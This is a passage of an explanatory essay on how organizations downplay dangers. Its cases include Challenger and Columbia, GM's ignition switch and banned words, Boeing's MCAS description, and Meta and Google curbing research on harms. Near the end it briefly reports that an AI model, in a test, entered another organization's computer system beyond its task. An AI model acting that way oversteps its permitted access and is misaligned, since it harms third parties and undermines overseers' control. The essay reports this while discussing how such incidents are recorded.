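Describing a risk as a threat to the brand can get a specialist a meeting and perhaps a budget for tests. If the company then fixes the system, the people it would have harmed are better off, whatever the directors' motives. Specialists don't always need to present a risk this way, though. One of the people Wang and colleagues interviewed found that appealing to coworkers' morals often worked.

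The argument also weakens when press attention fades. If the pressure cooker engineer wins money for new locks because reporters are calling, a finance manager can reasonably ask for it back when the calls stop, even though the old locks are still wearing out. One interviewee thought in 2023 that responsible AI was already less fashionable than it had been, and others described hiring freezes that left colleagues with less time for it. None of the interview studies tracked a budget during and after news coverage, so nobody knows how often organizations withdraw the money when coverage ends.

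Press attention is also selective, so specialists who argue from headlines have little to cite when the press has not covered a harm. One interviewee got "lots of great traction" for privacy assessments and bias tests, which colleagues had heard of, but much less for accountability, transparency or the effects of AI on workers.

Appealing to fear of publicity can even backfire on the person raising a risk. An interviewee at a social media company said the company was too scared to talk about its responsible-AI work, or to introduce anything that would make it visible, in case critics found fault with it. Another pointed out that even a weak lawsuit might reach discovery, when each side has to hand over documents, and turn up something embarrassing. A written warning is that kind of document, so executives who have learned to see a danger as a source of bad press have a reason to want fewer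 warnings.

Deng and colleagues cite several studies in which companies adopted fairness tools mainly for public relations. In an early study, some staff had instructions to "respond to, and ideally avoid, public calamities" instead of looking for harmful bias. This instruction recasts the risk of harm almost entirely as a reputational risk, because its aim is to prevent publicity.

A specialist who presents a risk to people as a risk to the brand still knows who could get hurt, but the director who repeats the brand argument to the executive committee may never have heard any other. Staff turnover makes this worse. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* describes an intern who had three bosses in three months and could not find out which projects his predecessors had already tried. If a specialist leaves and their slides are about the brand, the organization may lose track of who could get hurt.

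Specialists also invoke regulation, which Deng and colleagues describe as a powerful lever. Laws outlast news stories, so a budget justified by regulation should last longer. But regulation covers only the harms that legislators have thought of, and the argument is still about what could happen to the company.

### Challenger and the normalization of deviance

A warning can lose its force even when nobody who handles it is thinking about the organization's image. The best-documented case is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven astronauts. The rubber-like O-rings that sealed the joints of its booster rockets had failed and let hot gas burn through.

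The Presidential Commission on the Challenger accident found that O-rings had been damaged on earlier flights for years. It also found that NASA managers had decided the night before the launch to go ahead despite objections from engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters. Much of the press concluded that the managers had risked lives to keep to a schedule.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan began her research in 1986 with the same suspicion. Looking for a case of organizational misconduct, she picked three decisions in which NASA seemed to have broken its own rules. In the thirteenth month she discovered that all three had followed the rules. *Theorizing disaster* (Vaughan, 2004) describes how she then started again and reconstructed nearly a decade of decisions about the boosters, using a public archive of more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents and the transcripts of 160 interviews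 by government investigators.

Vaughan found a sequence that kept repeating. After a flight, engineers found damage to the O-rings and treated it as a possible sign of danger. They analysed it, concluded that the joint could tolerate that much damage, and classed it as an acceptable risk. The shuttle flew again and came back safely. The next time they found damage, they used the earlier decision as a precedent, and over the years they accepted more and more erosion. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. The engineers who prepared these risk assessments later opposed the Challenger launch.

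The signals were also hard to read as they arrived. Sometimes damage on one flight led to a fix, and several flights without damage followed. Some damage had a cause that seemed unlikely to recur. By the time damage was frequent, people were used to it.

Vaughan attributes the failure to intervene to structural secrecy, by which she means that an organization's division of labour, hierarchy and paperwork can keep people from grasping how serious a problem is, even if nobody hides anything. Before each launch, NASA held a Flight Readiness Review with four levels. At the lowest level, engineers argued for a day over thick packets of charts. By the top level, the charts had shrunk to two pages and the discussion to ten minutes, and the ambiguous and contradictory data had disappeared. Outside safety inspectors were more independent, but they visited infrequently and heard about a problem only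 if NASA's own engineers had called it serious.

Some companies deliberately restrict their engineers' vocabulary, but at NASA even the strongest words lost their meaning through routine use. In 1985 Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, warned in a memo of a "catastrophe" if nobody fixed the booster joints. At NASA, "catastrophe" was an official category for what would happen if a part failed, and more than 700 parts of the shuttle were in the same category as the boosters. According to Vaughan, managers therefore did not read the memo as the alarm it later seemed to be. People who wanted to convey real worry spoke of having "a bad day".

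Safeguards could weaken in a similar way. After heavy O-ring damage in 1985, NASA placed a "launch constraint" on the boosters, which a manager then waived before every remaining flight. The Commission took the waivers to mean that he had ignored the constraint, but Vaughan found that a constraint required an extra review and a waiver recorded the review's conclusion. So the manager had followed the procedure each time, even though the shuttle kept flying with the same joint.

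### The night before the launch

The forecast for the morning of the launch was below freezing. Thiokol's engineers feared that the cold would stop the O-rings from sealing, and the company advised NASA in writing not to launch below 53 degrees Fahrenheit. Thiokol and NASA discussed this by teleconference.

The engineers had to make their case with charts that Thiokol had earlier used to support launches, according to the safety consultancy Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*. NASA's specialists noticed the inconsistency and also pointed out that hot gas had leaked past a seal on a flight at 75 degrees, which seemed to undermine the link with cold. Allan McDonald, a Thiokol manager who opposed the launch, told the Presidential Commission that the data were "not totally conclusive", but that some of them pointed in the wrong direction and the conditions were "far from our experience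 base". An engineer might think that reason enough to wait, but it was a much weaker answer to somebody who wanted proof that the launch was unsafe.

Thiokol's team in Utah asked for a break to talk privately. During the break, one manager told another to take off his "engineering hat" and put on his management one, and the senior managers reversed the recommendation against launching. When the call resumed, Thiokol told NASA that it now supported the launch. Participants at the other sites did not know how the company had reached that decision.

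The warning lost something at every step. The engineers expressed their unease as a temperature limit, discussion of the limit turned into a dispute about inconclusive data, and the dispute ended in a recommendation to launch. The Presidential Commission found that the people with the final say at NASA did not know about the recent O-ring problems, Thiokol's original advice or its engineers' continuing opposition. It thought they would have been "highly unlikely" to launch if they had known all the facts.

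### Mistake or misconduct

Vaughan concluded that the launch was a "mistake, not misconduct". The managers believed the shuttle was safe to fly because of years of analysis they had done with the engineers, and they did not knowingly trade lives for the schedule. Schedule and cost still mattered, because budget cuts had turned NASA into something like a production business, where compromises between safety, cost and schedule were normal. This pressure shaped what people thought was safe, so they did not see the decision as a choice between safety and the schedule.

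Normalization is the main rival to recasting as an explanation of how organizations lose sight of danger. People who recast a danger still see a threat, if only to the organization, while people who normalize it stop seeing much of a threat to anybody. Some evidence suggests that image did not play an important role at NASA. The press regularly mocked the agency for delaying launches, so if it had feared bad headlines above all, it would probably have launched more punctually. Yet it kept delaying. It had postponed Challenger three times and the previous flight seven times, and the engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had earlier caused a two-month delay over the boosters.

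The Commission thought the top officials lacked facts, which suggests that better reporting would have saved the crew. Vaughan thought that people throughout the agency knew about the O-ring damage and had come to regard it as acceptable, in which case better reporting would have passed along the same judgment. Both can be partly right. The officials did not know that engineers had argued that night against launching, and such opposition had not yet come to seem routine.

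Vaughan's account has weaknesses. People who took part in a fatal decision have strong reason to remember thinking it was safe, although she checked their memories against documents from before the accident. Her reading of Boisjoly's memo is also debatable. He wrote that the catastrophe would mean loss of human life, which goes beyond citing an official category. Boisjoly objected to her book, telling her, "You make us sound like puppets." And the talk of hats sounds more like a manager asking a colleague to use a different standard than like a shared belief in safety. Normalization explains the years before the teleconference better than it explains the private conversation in Utah.

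### Columbia and the maintenance problem

On 16 January 2003, about 82 seconds after the shuttle Columbia took off, a piece of insulating foam broke off its fuel tank and hit the left wing. On 1 February, hot gas entered the wing through the damage as Columbia returned to Earth. The shuttle broke up and all seven astronauts died.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found that the shuttle's fuel tanks had shed foam on more than 80 percent of the flights with available pictures, although NASA's original specifications did not permit it. The foam usually chipped the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles, and technicians repaired them before the next flight, so managers came to regard foam strikes as a maintenance or "turnaround" matter. They could still discuss the strikes, plan for them and pay for the repairs, but treated the damage as work that might delay the next launch.

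During Columbia's flight, engineers could not tell from the launch film how badly the foam had damaged the wing. They wanted the military to photograph it in orbit, and the Board counted three separate requests. Managers looked for a formal requirement behind the requests, found none and dropped the matter. To get the pictures, the engineers would have had to show that the damage was dangerous, which they could not do without the pictures. The Board later judged that a rescue by another shuttle would have been difficult but might have been possible.

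Without pictures, the engineers relied partly on a computer model based on tests with much smaller debris. One of their slides had a reassuring title about the test data, but a line near the bottom gave the foam's possible volume as 1,920 cubic inches, compared with 3 in the tests. The Board said that a senior manager could easily read the slide without realizing that it concerned a threat to life. A manager then summarized the analysis aloud for the team in charge of the mission, which concluded that the foam posed no danger to the flight, though it might mean extra work afterwards.

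Concern for NASA's image may have played an indirect part. NASA had promised to complete the core of the International Space Station by February 2004, and the Board described the White House and Congress as having in effect put the agency on probation over its costs and deadlines. NASA's leaders therefore had its reputation to protect, while a manager several levels down saw only a launch date. When leaders set a deadline to protect an organization's reputation, it can affect how people below them handle warnings, even if those people never think about reputation.

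Vaughan warned in the last chapter of her 1996 book on Challenger that the same conditions were returning and that replacing individuals would not prevent another accident. After the Columbia accident, NASA set up a technical authority independent of the managers responsible for the schedule.

### Evidence that would tell the explanations apart

When an organization has lost sight of a danger, investigators can look for the reason by comparing how it treated its other dangers. If managers recast dangers as risks to reputation, they should have put the most effort into those that drew publicity. If they treated dangers as questions of schedule or cost, they should have focused on those that caused delays or expense. If they normalized dangers, their concern should have faded as the dangers recurred without harm, regardless of press coverage. A NASA manager gave Vaughan a comparison that points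 to cost. Before Challenger, he spent far more time on the boosters' parachutes than on their O-rings, because a booster whose parachute failed would sink and was expensive to lose. Eroding O-rings, he said, "didn't have serious economic consequences".

Private messages can also help show whether people have normalized a danger or recast it as a reputational risk. People who have normalized it should sound as confident among themselves as they do in public. If they admit the danger privately and discuss mainly who might find out, they have recast it. The absence of such messages is weaker evidence, since a group can recast a danger without admitting it in writing.

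Investigators can also look at what reopened the question. A new test result unknown outside the organization should matter to people who sincerely believe a system is safe, at least if it is too large to fit the precedents. People who have recast the danger as a reputational risk will respond more to a journalist's call, even one that brings no new information. After an accident, new evidence and journalists' calls usually come on the same day, so investigators learn more from cases where only one occurs.

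In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) argue that the conditions behind the Challenger disaster, such as pressure to ship and false comfort from past successes, also exist at frontier AI companies. But they concede that they have no proof that normalization is under way there. Developers' revisions of their safety policies, for example, could equally show that they are learning from experience. The researchers propose a test based on what prompts the revisions. If developers are learning, they expect revisions to follow new safety findings. If developers are normalizing danger, revisions should follow competitors' moves and the policies should grow more permissive. If developers are recasting safety risks as reputational ones, revisions would cluster after bad publicity and deal mostly with whatever the publicity was about. One company's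 revisions could show all of these patterns, because different people may handle the same warning differently on its way up.

Investigators need records from before the harm, and they need to choose them without hindsight. The Commission had three months and searched its files by keyword. It was shocked to find "acceptable risk" on the booster charts, but the same phrase appeared on the charts for every other part of the shuttle. Of the fifteen working engineers on the teleconference, it called as witnesses the seven who had opposed the launch and none of those who had supported it. Vaughan could correct its account because the Commission had the power to demand NASA's documents and later deposited them in a public archive. Researchers who study AI companies rarely have comparable records. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* is based on 25 interviews, obtained by contacting more than 150 people.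 Many of those who declined cited non-disclosure agreements or advice from their companies' lawyers.

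## How rules about wording hide a defect

An American carmaker that decides one of its models has a safety-related defect must tell the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) within five working days, and must also notify the owners. If it decides that the same fault is merely annoying, it can send its dealers advice or do nothing. NHTSA's *Consent Order* of May 2014 with General Motors (GM) restates the five-day rule. The five days start when the company reaches a conclusion about the fault, and people reach and record conclusions in words, so whoever chooses the words helps decide who hears about the fault and how soon.

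### The General Motors ignition switch

The Chevrolet Cobalt, the Saturn Ion and several other small GM cars of the 2000s had an ignition switch that turned too easily. A driver's knee or a heavy key ring could move the key from "run" to "accessory" while the car was moving. The engine then cut out, the driver lost power steering and power brakes, and the airbags stopped working.

GM later admitted most of the history in a statement of facts that it agreed with the Justice Department (2015). Tests in 2001 and early 2002 showed that the switch turned with less force than GM's specification required. The engineer in charge approved it anyway, writing that he was "tired of the switch from hell." Customers, GM's test drivers and motoring journalists soon reported that their cars had stalled.

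In November 2004 GM opened the first of six engineering inquiries. The engineers knew about the stalling but classed it as a matter of "customer convenience". Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor whom GM hired to find out why the recall took so long, told a Senate committee that the engineers did not understand that the airbags would fail when the key turned to accessory (*Testimony of Anton R. Valukas*, 2014). GM staff said that cost was irrelevant to safety problems, but because they had decided this was not one, they spent months debating which repairs were worth the money. They turned down a change to the head of the key that would have cost less than a dollar a car.

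GM had people who could have corrected them. Some employees had understood by 2001 that the airbags would not work if the ignition was off. According to *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (Valukas, 2014), one of the committees that considered the repairs included engineers from different parts of the car so that somebody would notice such connections. People could also see a danger without knowing about the airbags. The Cobalt's performance manager thought that a sudden loss of power steering and brakes could be a safety problem in itself and that GM should fix it whatever the cost, but the others overruled him.

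Critics doubt that the mistake was entirely innocent. The Center for Auto Safety (2014), a consumer group, accused Valukas of leaving out documents showing that GM's top managers considered stalling a safety defect. It also pointed out in its *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report* that stalling had led to more than 300 safety recalls. But GM staff had argued to NHTSA in 2005 that a stall was not necessarily a safety defect, and NHTSA had agreed.

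GM used different names for the problem depending on the year and the audience. The 2009 entry comes from CNNMoney's *GM deleted references to engines stalling* (2014), which summarizes Valukas's report. The other entries come from the statement of facts and the consent order.

| Date | Occasion | How GM described the problem |
|---|---|---|
| February 2005 | First notice to dealers | "Engine Stalls" |
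| March 2005 | First engineering inquiry closes | No "acceptable business case" for a repair |
| June 2005 | Answer to a newspaper | Not a safety issue |
| December 2005 | Formal bulletin to dealers | "Inadvertent turning off" |
| 2009 | Presentation that reached a senior executive | A way to reduce warranty costs |
| 2011 | Engineers and lawyers review fatal crashes | A crash-sensing "anomaly" |
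| February 2014 | Notice to NHTSA | A safety-related defect |

The word "stall" disappeared between February and December 2005 because the manager who controlled the wording removed it from a draft of the December bulletin. Valukas wrote that "stall" was a "hot" word at GM because it might suggest that the car needed a recall rather than a bulletin. In the statement of facts, GM admitted that the manager left the word out to avoid attracting NHTSA's attention, although he knew that customers would naturally say their cars had stalled. A dealer who searched GM's bulletins for "stall" would not have found this one. The bulletin offered a small insert that made the key less likely to turn, and by 2014 only about 430 customers had received one. GM eventually recalled about 2.2 million cars in the United States.

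In July 2005, a 16-year-old driver was killed in Maryland when her Cobalt's airbags did not deploy. The car's recorder showed that the key was in the accessory position. After two teenagers died in a Wisconsin crash in 2006, a police officer examined the wreck and wrote that the position of the key had apparently stopped the airbags from deploying, a connection GM's engineers had missed. GM had the police report in its files from 2007, but the lawyers and engineers who worked on airbag cases did not learn of it until 2014.

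From about spring 2012, some GM staff knew that the switch was a deadly defect. They took another 20 months to tell NHTSA, partly because they wanted a complete explanation and enough spare parts first. Valukas described a habit employees called the "GM nod", in which everybody at a meeting agrees to a plan and then does nothing. In the "GM salute", employees crossed their arms and pointed outwards to show that someone else was responsible. He also found that people were nervous about writing down safety concerns, according to The Vindicator's *Valukas' GM faulty ignition switch report released*.

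GM acknowledged 15 deaths in crashes where the switch may have kept the front airbags from deploying. IndustryWeek's *GM Reaches Settlement After Criminal Ignition Probe* (2015) reports that the victims' fund GM set up accepted claims for 124 deaths and 275 injuries. Part of the gap comes from how each side defined the defect. The Center for Auto Safety complained that calling it an airbag defect reduced the number of victims counted, since a driver who loses power steering may crash in a way that an airbag can't help.

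GM paid $35 million, the most the law allowed, for notifying NHTSA late, and $900 million to settle the criminal case. American law has no criminal penalty for failing to report a known safety defect, so prosecutors had to rely on laws against fraud and concealment.

### The words GM told engineers to avoid

NHTSA's *Consent Order* (2014) attaches slides from a GM training session for engineers in January 2008. The slides list "judgment words" to keep out of reports and presentations. Newspapers enjoyed the wilder entries, such as "Kevorkianesque", "rolling sarcophagus" and "you're toast", but the list also contained "safety", "serious", "critical", "dangerous", "failure", "problem" and "defect".

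In its slides, GM gave engineers substitutes for some of the words it discouraged. They were to write "issue, condition, matter" instead of "problem", "has potential safety implications" instead of "safety", and "does not perform to design" instead of "defect". For "failed", GM suggested much better substitutes, such as "broke and separated 10 mm" or a note that a part had ignited, with the height of the flame and the time it took to grow.

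GM also reviewed ten weeks of safety comments by employees who drove company cars, and judged that 34 percent of the comments contained inappropriate language. As a good example, it cited a comment that the windscreen wipers ran for three or four seconds and then stopped for seven or eight minutes. Its examples of unhelpful comments included "This is a safety and security issue" and "Dangerous... almost caused accident". An engineer can do more with the comment about the wipers, but someone deciding which comment to read first would want to know about the near accident. A better instruction would have been to describe what happened in the near accident.

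Engineers need words for severity in their ordinary work. In a failure mode and effects analysis, they list the ways a part can fail and rate how bad each failure would be. Quality Digest questioned how anyone could do that while avoiding "critical", "serious" and "safety". GM presumably still let its engineers fill in the forms, but it taught them that expressing the same judgement in a report was risky.

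When NHTSA announced the order, it said that GM "desperately" needed to rethink the philosophy behind such documents (NHTSA, 2014). GM had to train its staff to discuss defects openly and to disavow the advice in the slides explicitly. That commitment has no end date, although GM completed the three-year order in 2017. For at least a year, GM also had to review its new service bulletins with NHTSA every month. These reviews were a practical remedy because officials would see a bulletin like the one of December 2005 whether or not it contained a word that alarmed them. GM's spokesman said in 2014 that the company's safety culture had changed since the slides (The Hill, *GM to staff*).

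### How much harm the wording did

The 2008 slides came too late to cause the most important mistakes. GM's engineers had decided by the summer of 2005 that stalling was not a safety matter, and they used the word "stall" freely in reaching that decision. The February 2005 notice to dealers also used the word but led to no repair. If GM had never restricted anyone's vocabulary, the engineers would probably still have overlooked the airbags and rejected the new key as too expensive.

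Even the missing word in the December bulletin hid less than it might seem. GM had already admitted to the press in June that a driver could cut the engine by bumping the key. The bulletin also mentioned a loss of electrical systems, and in 2007 this was enough for researchers at Indiana University to connect it with the failed airbags. The main reason so few people received the inserts was that GM told dealers to offer them only to customers who complained.

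The wording also made the first mistake harder to correct. The label "customer convenience" made cost a legitimate reason to refuse a repair. Once it was in place, a dealer was less likely to connect a customer's stall with the bulletin, the regulator had less reason to ask questions, and an executive could look at a presentation on the switch and see only warranty costs. Any of them might have reopened the question, though we cannot know whether they would have. GM's manager evidently thought that NHTSA might, because that was why he removed the word.

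His decision is also the clearest sign of recasting in the case. The engineers of 2004 and 2005 seem mostly to have made an honest mistake, but a manager who removes a word to keep a regulator from noticing is treating the regulator's attention as the danger, even if he also believes the car is safe. By 2012 GM's staff had correctly named the problem and still waited, so neither the misclassification nor the wording rules explain the last 20 months of delay.

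### Boeing's "new function"

At GM, people misjudged the hazard first and adopted the cautious wording later, whereas at Boeing, people chose a description for its effect on a procedure years before the aircraft carried passengers.

The 737 MAX, a new version of an old airliner, tended to pitch its nose up in some conditions, so Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which automatically pushed the nose down. MCAS could act on data from a single sensor. After faulty readings set it off, a 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total.

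Boeing wanted airlines to be able to move their pilots to the 737 MAX with little extra training, and MCAS, a new flight-control function, could draw more scrutiny from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). In 2013 Boeing employees decided to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to the existing speed trim system. The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), as quoted by AirInsight, traces the decision to fears about cost and "a greater certification and training impact". One of the people who agreed to the decision was an authorized representative, a Boeing employee whom the FAA had appointed to check the company's work on its behalf.

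The description was defensible in a narrow sense, since MCAS and speed trim moved the same part of the tail. But Boeing later changed MCAS so it could also act at low speeds. In a 2021 settlement, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had concealed this change from the FAA officials who set training requirements. After the concealment, the FAA left MCAS out of its report on pilot training, and U.S. airlines' manuals omitted it too. Prosecutors tried only one of the pilots, and a jury acquitted him.

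Boeing also had a warning that used the most severe official term, but such a warning doesn't protect anyone if it stays with people who have a reason to keep it to themselves. In 2012, one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by itself in a simulator, and found the result "catastrophic". According to the House report, four authorized representatives knew about the test, and investigators found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.

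More scrutiny might not have prevented the crashes. The House Transportation Committee also blamed faulty technical assumptions by Boeing's engineers and weak oversight by the FAA, which might have missed the reliance on a single sensor even in a longer review. The committee's majority staff wrote the report, so it represents one party's reading. Still, the FAA and the airlines' pilots were most likely to question those assumptions, and Boeing's description gave them less reason to do so.

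The criminal case ended without a conviction. The Justice Department had charged Boeing in 2021 with conspiring to defraud the United States but agreed to defer prosecution. In May 2024 it found that Boeing had broken the terms of that agreement, as ch-aviation recounts. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal. The two sides renegotiated for six months, and by late May 2025 they had dropped the guilty plea, according to Fortune (2025). Under the new agreement, Boeing would pay or invest $1.1 billion and could choose its own compliance consultant instead of having an independent monitor.

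O'Connor dismissed the charge on 6 November 2025 at the government's request. He said he had no authority to refuse, although in his view the deal failed to secure "the necessary accountability" (Insurance Journal, 2026). The victims' families appealed. The Fifth Circuit (2026) ruled against them on 31 March 2026 and declined in May to rehear the case (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*).

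### The lawyers' case for careful wording

Company lawyers have good reasons to worry about what engineers write. Much of it can come out in discovery, and jurors who already know that someone died will read it with that in mind. An engineer may write an angry email about a part that somebody else designed and be wrong. "Defect" is also a legal term that carries consequences, and an engineer who uses it may mean only that a part needs more work. GM warned in the 2008 slides that others could take an engineer's words out of context and make them seem "much worse than what was intended".

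GM had already seen an employee's memo used against it in court. In 1973 a junior engineer, Edward Ivey, estimated in a memo that deaths in fuel-tank fires cost GM $2.40 a car, counting each death at $200,000. He added that it was impossible to put a value on human life. In 1999 the memo was used at trial by lawyers for six people who had been burned in a Chevrolet Malibu after a drunk driver hit it at 70 miles an hour. The jury awarded the six $4.9 billion, which the court later cut to about $1.2 billion. GM had argued in earlier cases that Ivey's analysis was his own and did not reflect company policy.

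That defence failed because plaintiffs also obtained a note by a GM lawyer who had found the memo in 1981. He wrote that it was among the most damaging papers the company could ever have to produce, and that he would never want plaintiffs to know about Ivey. Similarly, in the ignition switch case, GM admitted to prosecutors that it had deliberately omitted the word "stall". Companies that try to keep a danger out of their documents may create more damaging evidence than the documents they feared.

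Restrained language may also improve safety. If engineers call every minor fault a deathtrap, managers will stop reacting to the word, much as NASA's managers had grown used to "catastrophe". Staff who know how to describe a danger without exaggerating may also be more willing to write about it. These are reasons to advise staff on how to describe hazards, but not to put "safety" on a list of words to avoid.

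Careful wording also cannot remove the information that hurts a company most in court. GM's slides quoted a Ford engineer's memo from 2000, which recommended a campaign to fix the door handles on certain vehicles. The memo contains no adjectives or speculation. A jury would find it damaging that an engineer had recommended a repair, and only silence or a false record could have hidden that.

### Where to draw the line

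A writer can safely drop insults, guesses about other people's motives, and adjectives used in place of measurements. A reader should still be able to learn from the sentence what happened, under what conditions, who could get hurt and how badly, and what the writer does not know. An edit has removed the hazard from the report if it would send the report to a different department or lower its priority without new evidence to justify the change.

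Suppose a GM engineer in 2004 had written, "This switch is a deathtrap." That expresses alarm but gives a colleague nothing to test. A careful version would read, "At 45 miles an hour my knee turned the key, the engine stopped and I lost power steering and brakes; I could have crashed, and I don't know whether the airbags would have worked." A version that used GM's substitutes would read, "The ignition switch does not perform to design." Both revisions are calm and accurate, but the first gives a safety engineer a reason to check the airbags that day. The second could also describe a switch that feels loose.

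Some of GM's recommended substitutes give an engineer more information than the original word, as when "broke and separated 10 mm" replaces "failed". Others give less, as when "does not perform to design" replaces "defect". A company could keep only the first kind of advice without losing anything its lawyers have a legitimate reason to want.

When a model does something unexpected, AI developers also have to choose what to call it. Anthropic, for example, disclosed in its prospectus that a model had entered another organization's computer system during a test. Staff could record this as a security incident, a badly configured test or a sign of misalignment. Each name implies a cause and may send the report to a different team before anyone has established the cause. It would be safer to first record what the model did, what it had permission to do and who could have been harmed, and to let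 all three teams read that record before choosing a name.

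## How companies control research on the harms of their products

The pressure cooker company can avoid arguments about wording if nobody studies the locks. Suppose an engineer wants to collect 500 used cookers and measure the wear on their locks. If she finds 40 locks close to failure, an employee can leak that number, and an injured customer's lawyer can demand it in discovery. If she never runs the test, the company has no number to leak or hand over, even though the locks wear just as fast.

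A company worried about its image can gain by not studying whether its products cause harm. If it does study them, its lawyers and communications staff can review the findings before anyone publishes them. It can also have its lawyers direct the research from the start. American courts let a company withhold confidential communications made to obtain legal advice, a protection known as privilege. Privilege doesn't cover the underlying facts, such as how worn a lock is, but a company may claim it for a report that its lawyers commissioned.

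Companies also have ordinary reasons to stop or edit a study. The method may be poor, or the paper may reveal a trade secret. A company that stops a weak study because it wants a reliable answer will usually start a better one, so whether it studied the question again can help show why it stopped.

### Meta's deactivation study

In 2020 researchers at Meta, which owns Facebook, worked with the survey firm Nielsen on Project Mercury, a study of what happens when people stop using Facebook. Those who stopped for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison, according to internal documents quoted in Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025). American school districts suing Meta and other social media companies made the findings public in a court filing in November 2025.

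The school districts allege that Meta stopped further work and said internally that the "existing media narrative" about the company had tainted the results. One staff member wrote that the study "does show causal impact on social comparison". Staff also assured Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global public policy, that the conclusions were valid, according to The Express Tribune (2025). MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Meta Accused of Concealing Research on Social Media’s Mental Health Impact* reports that another employee compared keeping the results quiet to the tobacco industry's conduct. The districts also say that Meta later told Congress it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, replied that the company had stopped the study because its methodology was flawed, according to MTV Lebanon.

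Stone may have had a point, because people who give up Facebook for a week know that they have done so, and after years of critical press some of them may expect to feel better. The remark about a media narrative may have been a clumsy way of saying this. A week of self-reported moods also reveals little about lasting harm to teenagers. But researchers can address these weaknesses, for example by running the study for longer or comparing people who give up Facebook with people who give up some other app. If the school districts are right that Meta ended the work, the flaws explain why it didn't publish the result, but they don't explain why it stopped the research instead of improving it.

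### Research on children in virtual reality

In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, gave Congress internal research on how Meta's products affected teenagers' mental health. Four years later, six current and former employees publicly alleged that Meta had since blocked, censored and deleted research on harm to young people, according to *Blackburn Leads Bipartisan Colleagues in Demanding Answers from Meta* (2025), from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office.

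The most detailed account is *Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn* (2025), his testimony to a Senate subcommittee. Sattizahn was a researcher at Meta from 2018 to 2024 and led safety research on its virtual reality headsets. He testified that Meta had responded to Haugen's disclosures by taking control of every stage of research.

| Control | What Sattizahn described at Meta | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
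| Limits on questions | The company decided which topics, questions and methods researchers could use | The finding itself |
| Legal supervision | Lawyers had to approve plans, data and reports | Candid discussion, and possibly outsiders' access |
| Outside storage | Contractors held reports of harm so that Meta could claim not to know about them | The company's own use of the reports |
| Rewriting | Reviewers softened claims or cut findings from reports | The severity of the harm and the product involved |
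| Isolation | Researchers could not share sensitive work with other teams | The chance for designers to fix the problem |
| Destruction | The company had recordings and notes destroyed | The chance to check or reanalyse the evidence |

Meta applied several of these controls to its virtual reality research. In an early survey by Sattizahn's team, 44 percent of headset users reported some kind of harm in the previous three weeks. The harm had caused anxiety or stress for 47 percent of women and 23 percent of men. After these studies, Sattizahn testified, Meta removed the questions about psychological and emotional harm because it considered the answers too "risky" to know. It also told him to describe the harm as an industry-wide problem rather than single out Meta. Without the questions, nobody could repeat the measurement to see whether a safety feature had helped. Describing the harm as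 industry-wide made the reports less useful for working out what was wrong with Meta's own headset.

In Germany, Sattizahn's team learned that adults or other users had demanded sex acts and nude photos from children. Sattizahn said Meta ordered him to erase the evidence. WCPO's *Whistleblowers say Meta hid harms to children on its virtual reality platforms* reports that Cayce Savage, who led research on young people's use of Meta's virtual reality headsets, testified that the company had explicitly told her not to study what kinds of harm children were experiencing.

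MyJoyOnline reported that Meta called the central claims at the hearing "nonsense". According to Tech Digest, Stone said the claims rested on "selectively leaked internal documents" and that Meta had no blanket ban on research involving young people. Savage's testimony and Stone's statement about the ban could both be true, since a company can allow research on children in general and still forbid researchers to ask a particular question.

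The 44 percent figure should be read with care because it counts rudeness, which 39 percent of users reported, as harm. Much of Sattizahn's testimony also concerns a different motive, growth. He said that Meta rejected simple safety features, and opened a virtual reality app to children without any safety research, because it wanted people to spend more time on its products. Those decisions need not have involved any concern about image. Removing a survey question because the answer is risky to know is much closer to treating a substantive risk as a reputational one, since it does nothing about the harm and reduces only the company's exposure to evidence of it.

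### Google's "sensitive topics" review

Google used a milder control, mostly on research that its scientists wanted to publish. In 2020 it began asking them to consult legal, policy and public relations teams before working on certain subjects, including bias in Google's own services, face analysis, the oil industry, China and systems that recommend content. Google told staff that even projects that seem harmless can raise "ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues", according to Insurance Journal's *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020), a Reuters story.

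Reviewers asked researchers not to cast Google's technology in a negative light in at least three papers. In one case, a senior manager told researchers writing about recommendation systems to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but not to hide from the real challenges. The draft included concerns that such systems could promote disinformation, discriminatory results and political polarization. The published paper said instead that they can promote accurate information, fairness and diversity of content. The researchers also removed all references to Google products, including YouTube.

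The review had less effect on a paper about extracting private data from language models. Its authors exchanged more than 100 emails with reviewers but still published the central finding that a model can reproduce personal information from its training data. According to Silicon UK's *Google To Change Review Process Of Scientist Work*, co-author Nicholas Carlini complained to colleagues about "deeply insidious" edits by company lawyers, who had changed "concerns" to "considerations" and "dangers" to "risks". He also said that they had made the authors delete the finding that the model leaked copyrighted material. The word changes resemble General Motors' list for engineers and probably misled few specialists. Deleting a finding is more serious because readers cannot recover it.

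The dispute became public in December 2020, when Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's team on ethics in AI, left the company. She said Google had fired her for questioning an order not to publish a paper on the harms of language models, while Google said she had resigned. In February 2021 Jeff Dean, who ran the research division, told staff that the review of papers on sensitive topics "is and was confusing". Google promised clearer rules, a risk questionnaire and no extra vetting for most papers. That month it also fired Margaret Mitchell, the ethics team's other leader, who had called such restrictions censorship. Google said she had moved files outside the company.

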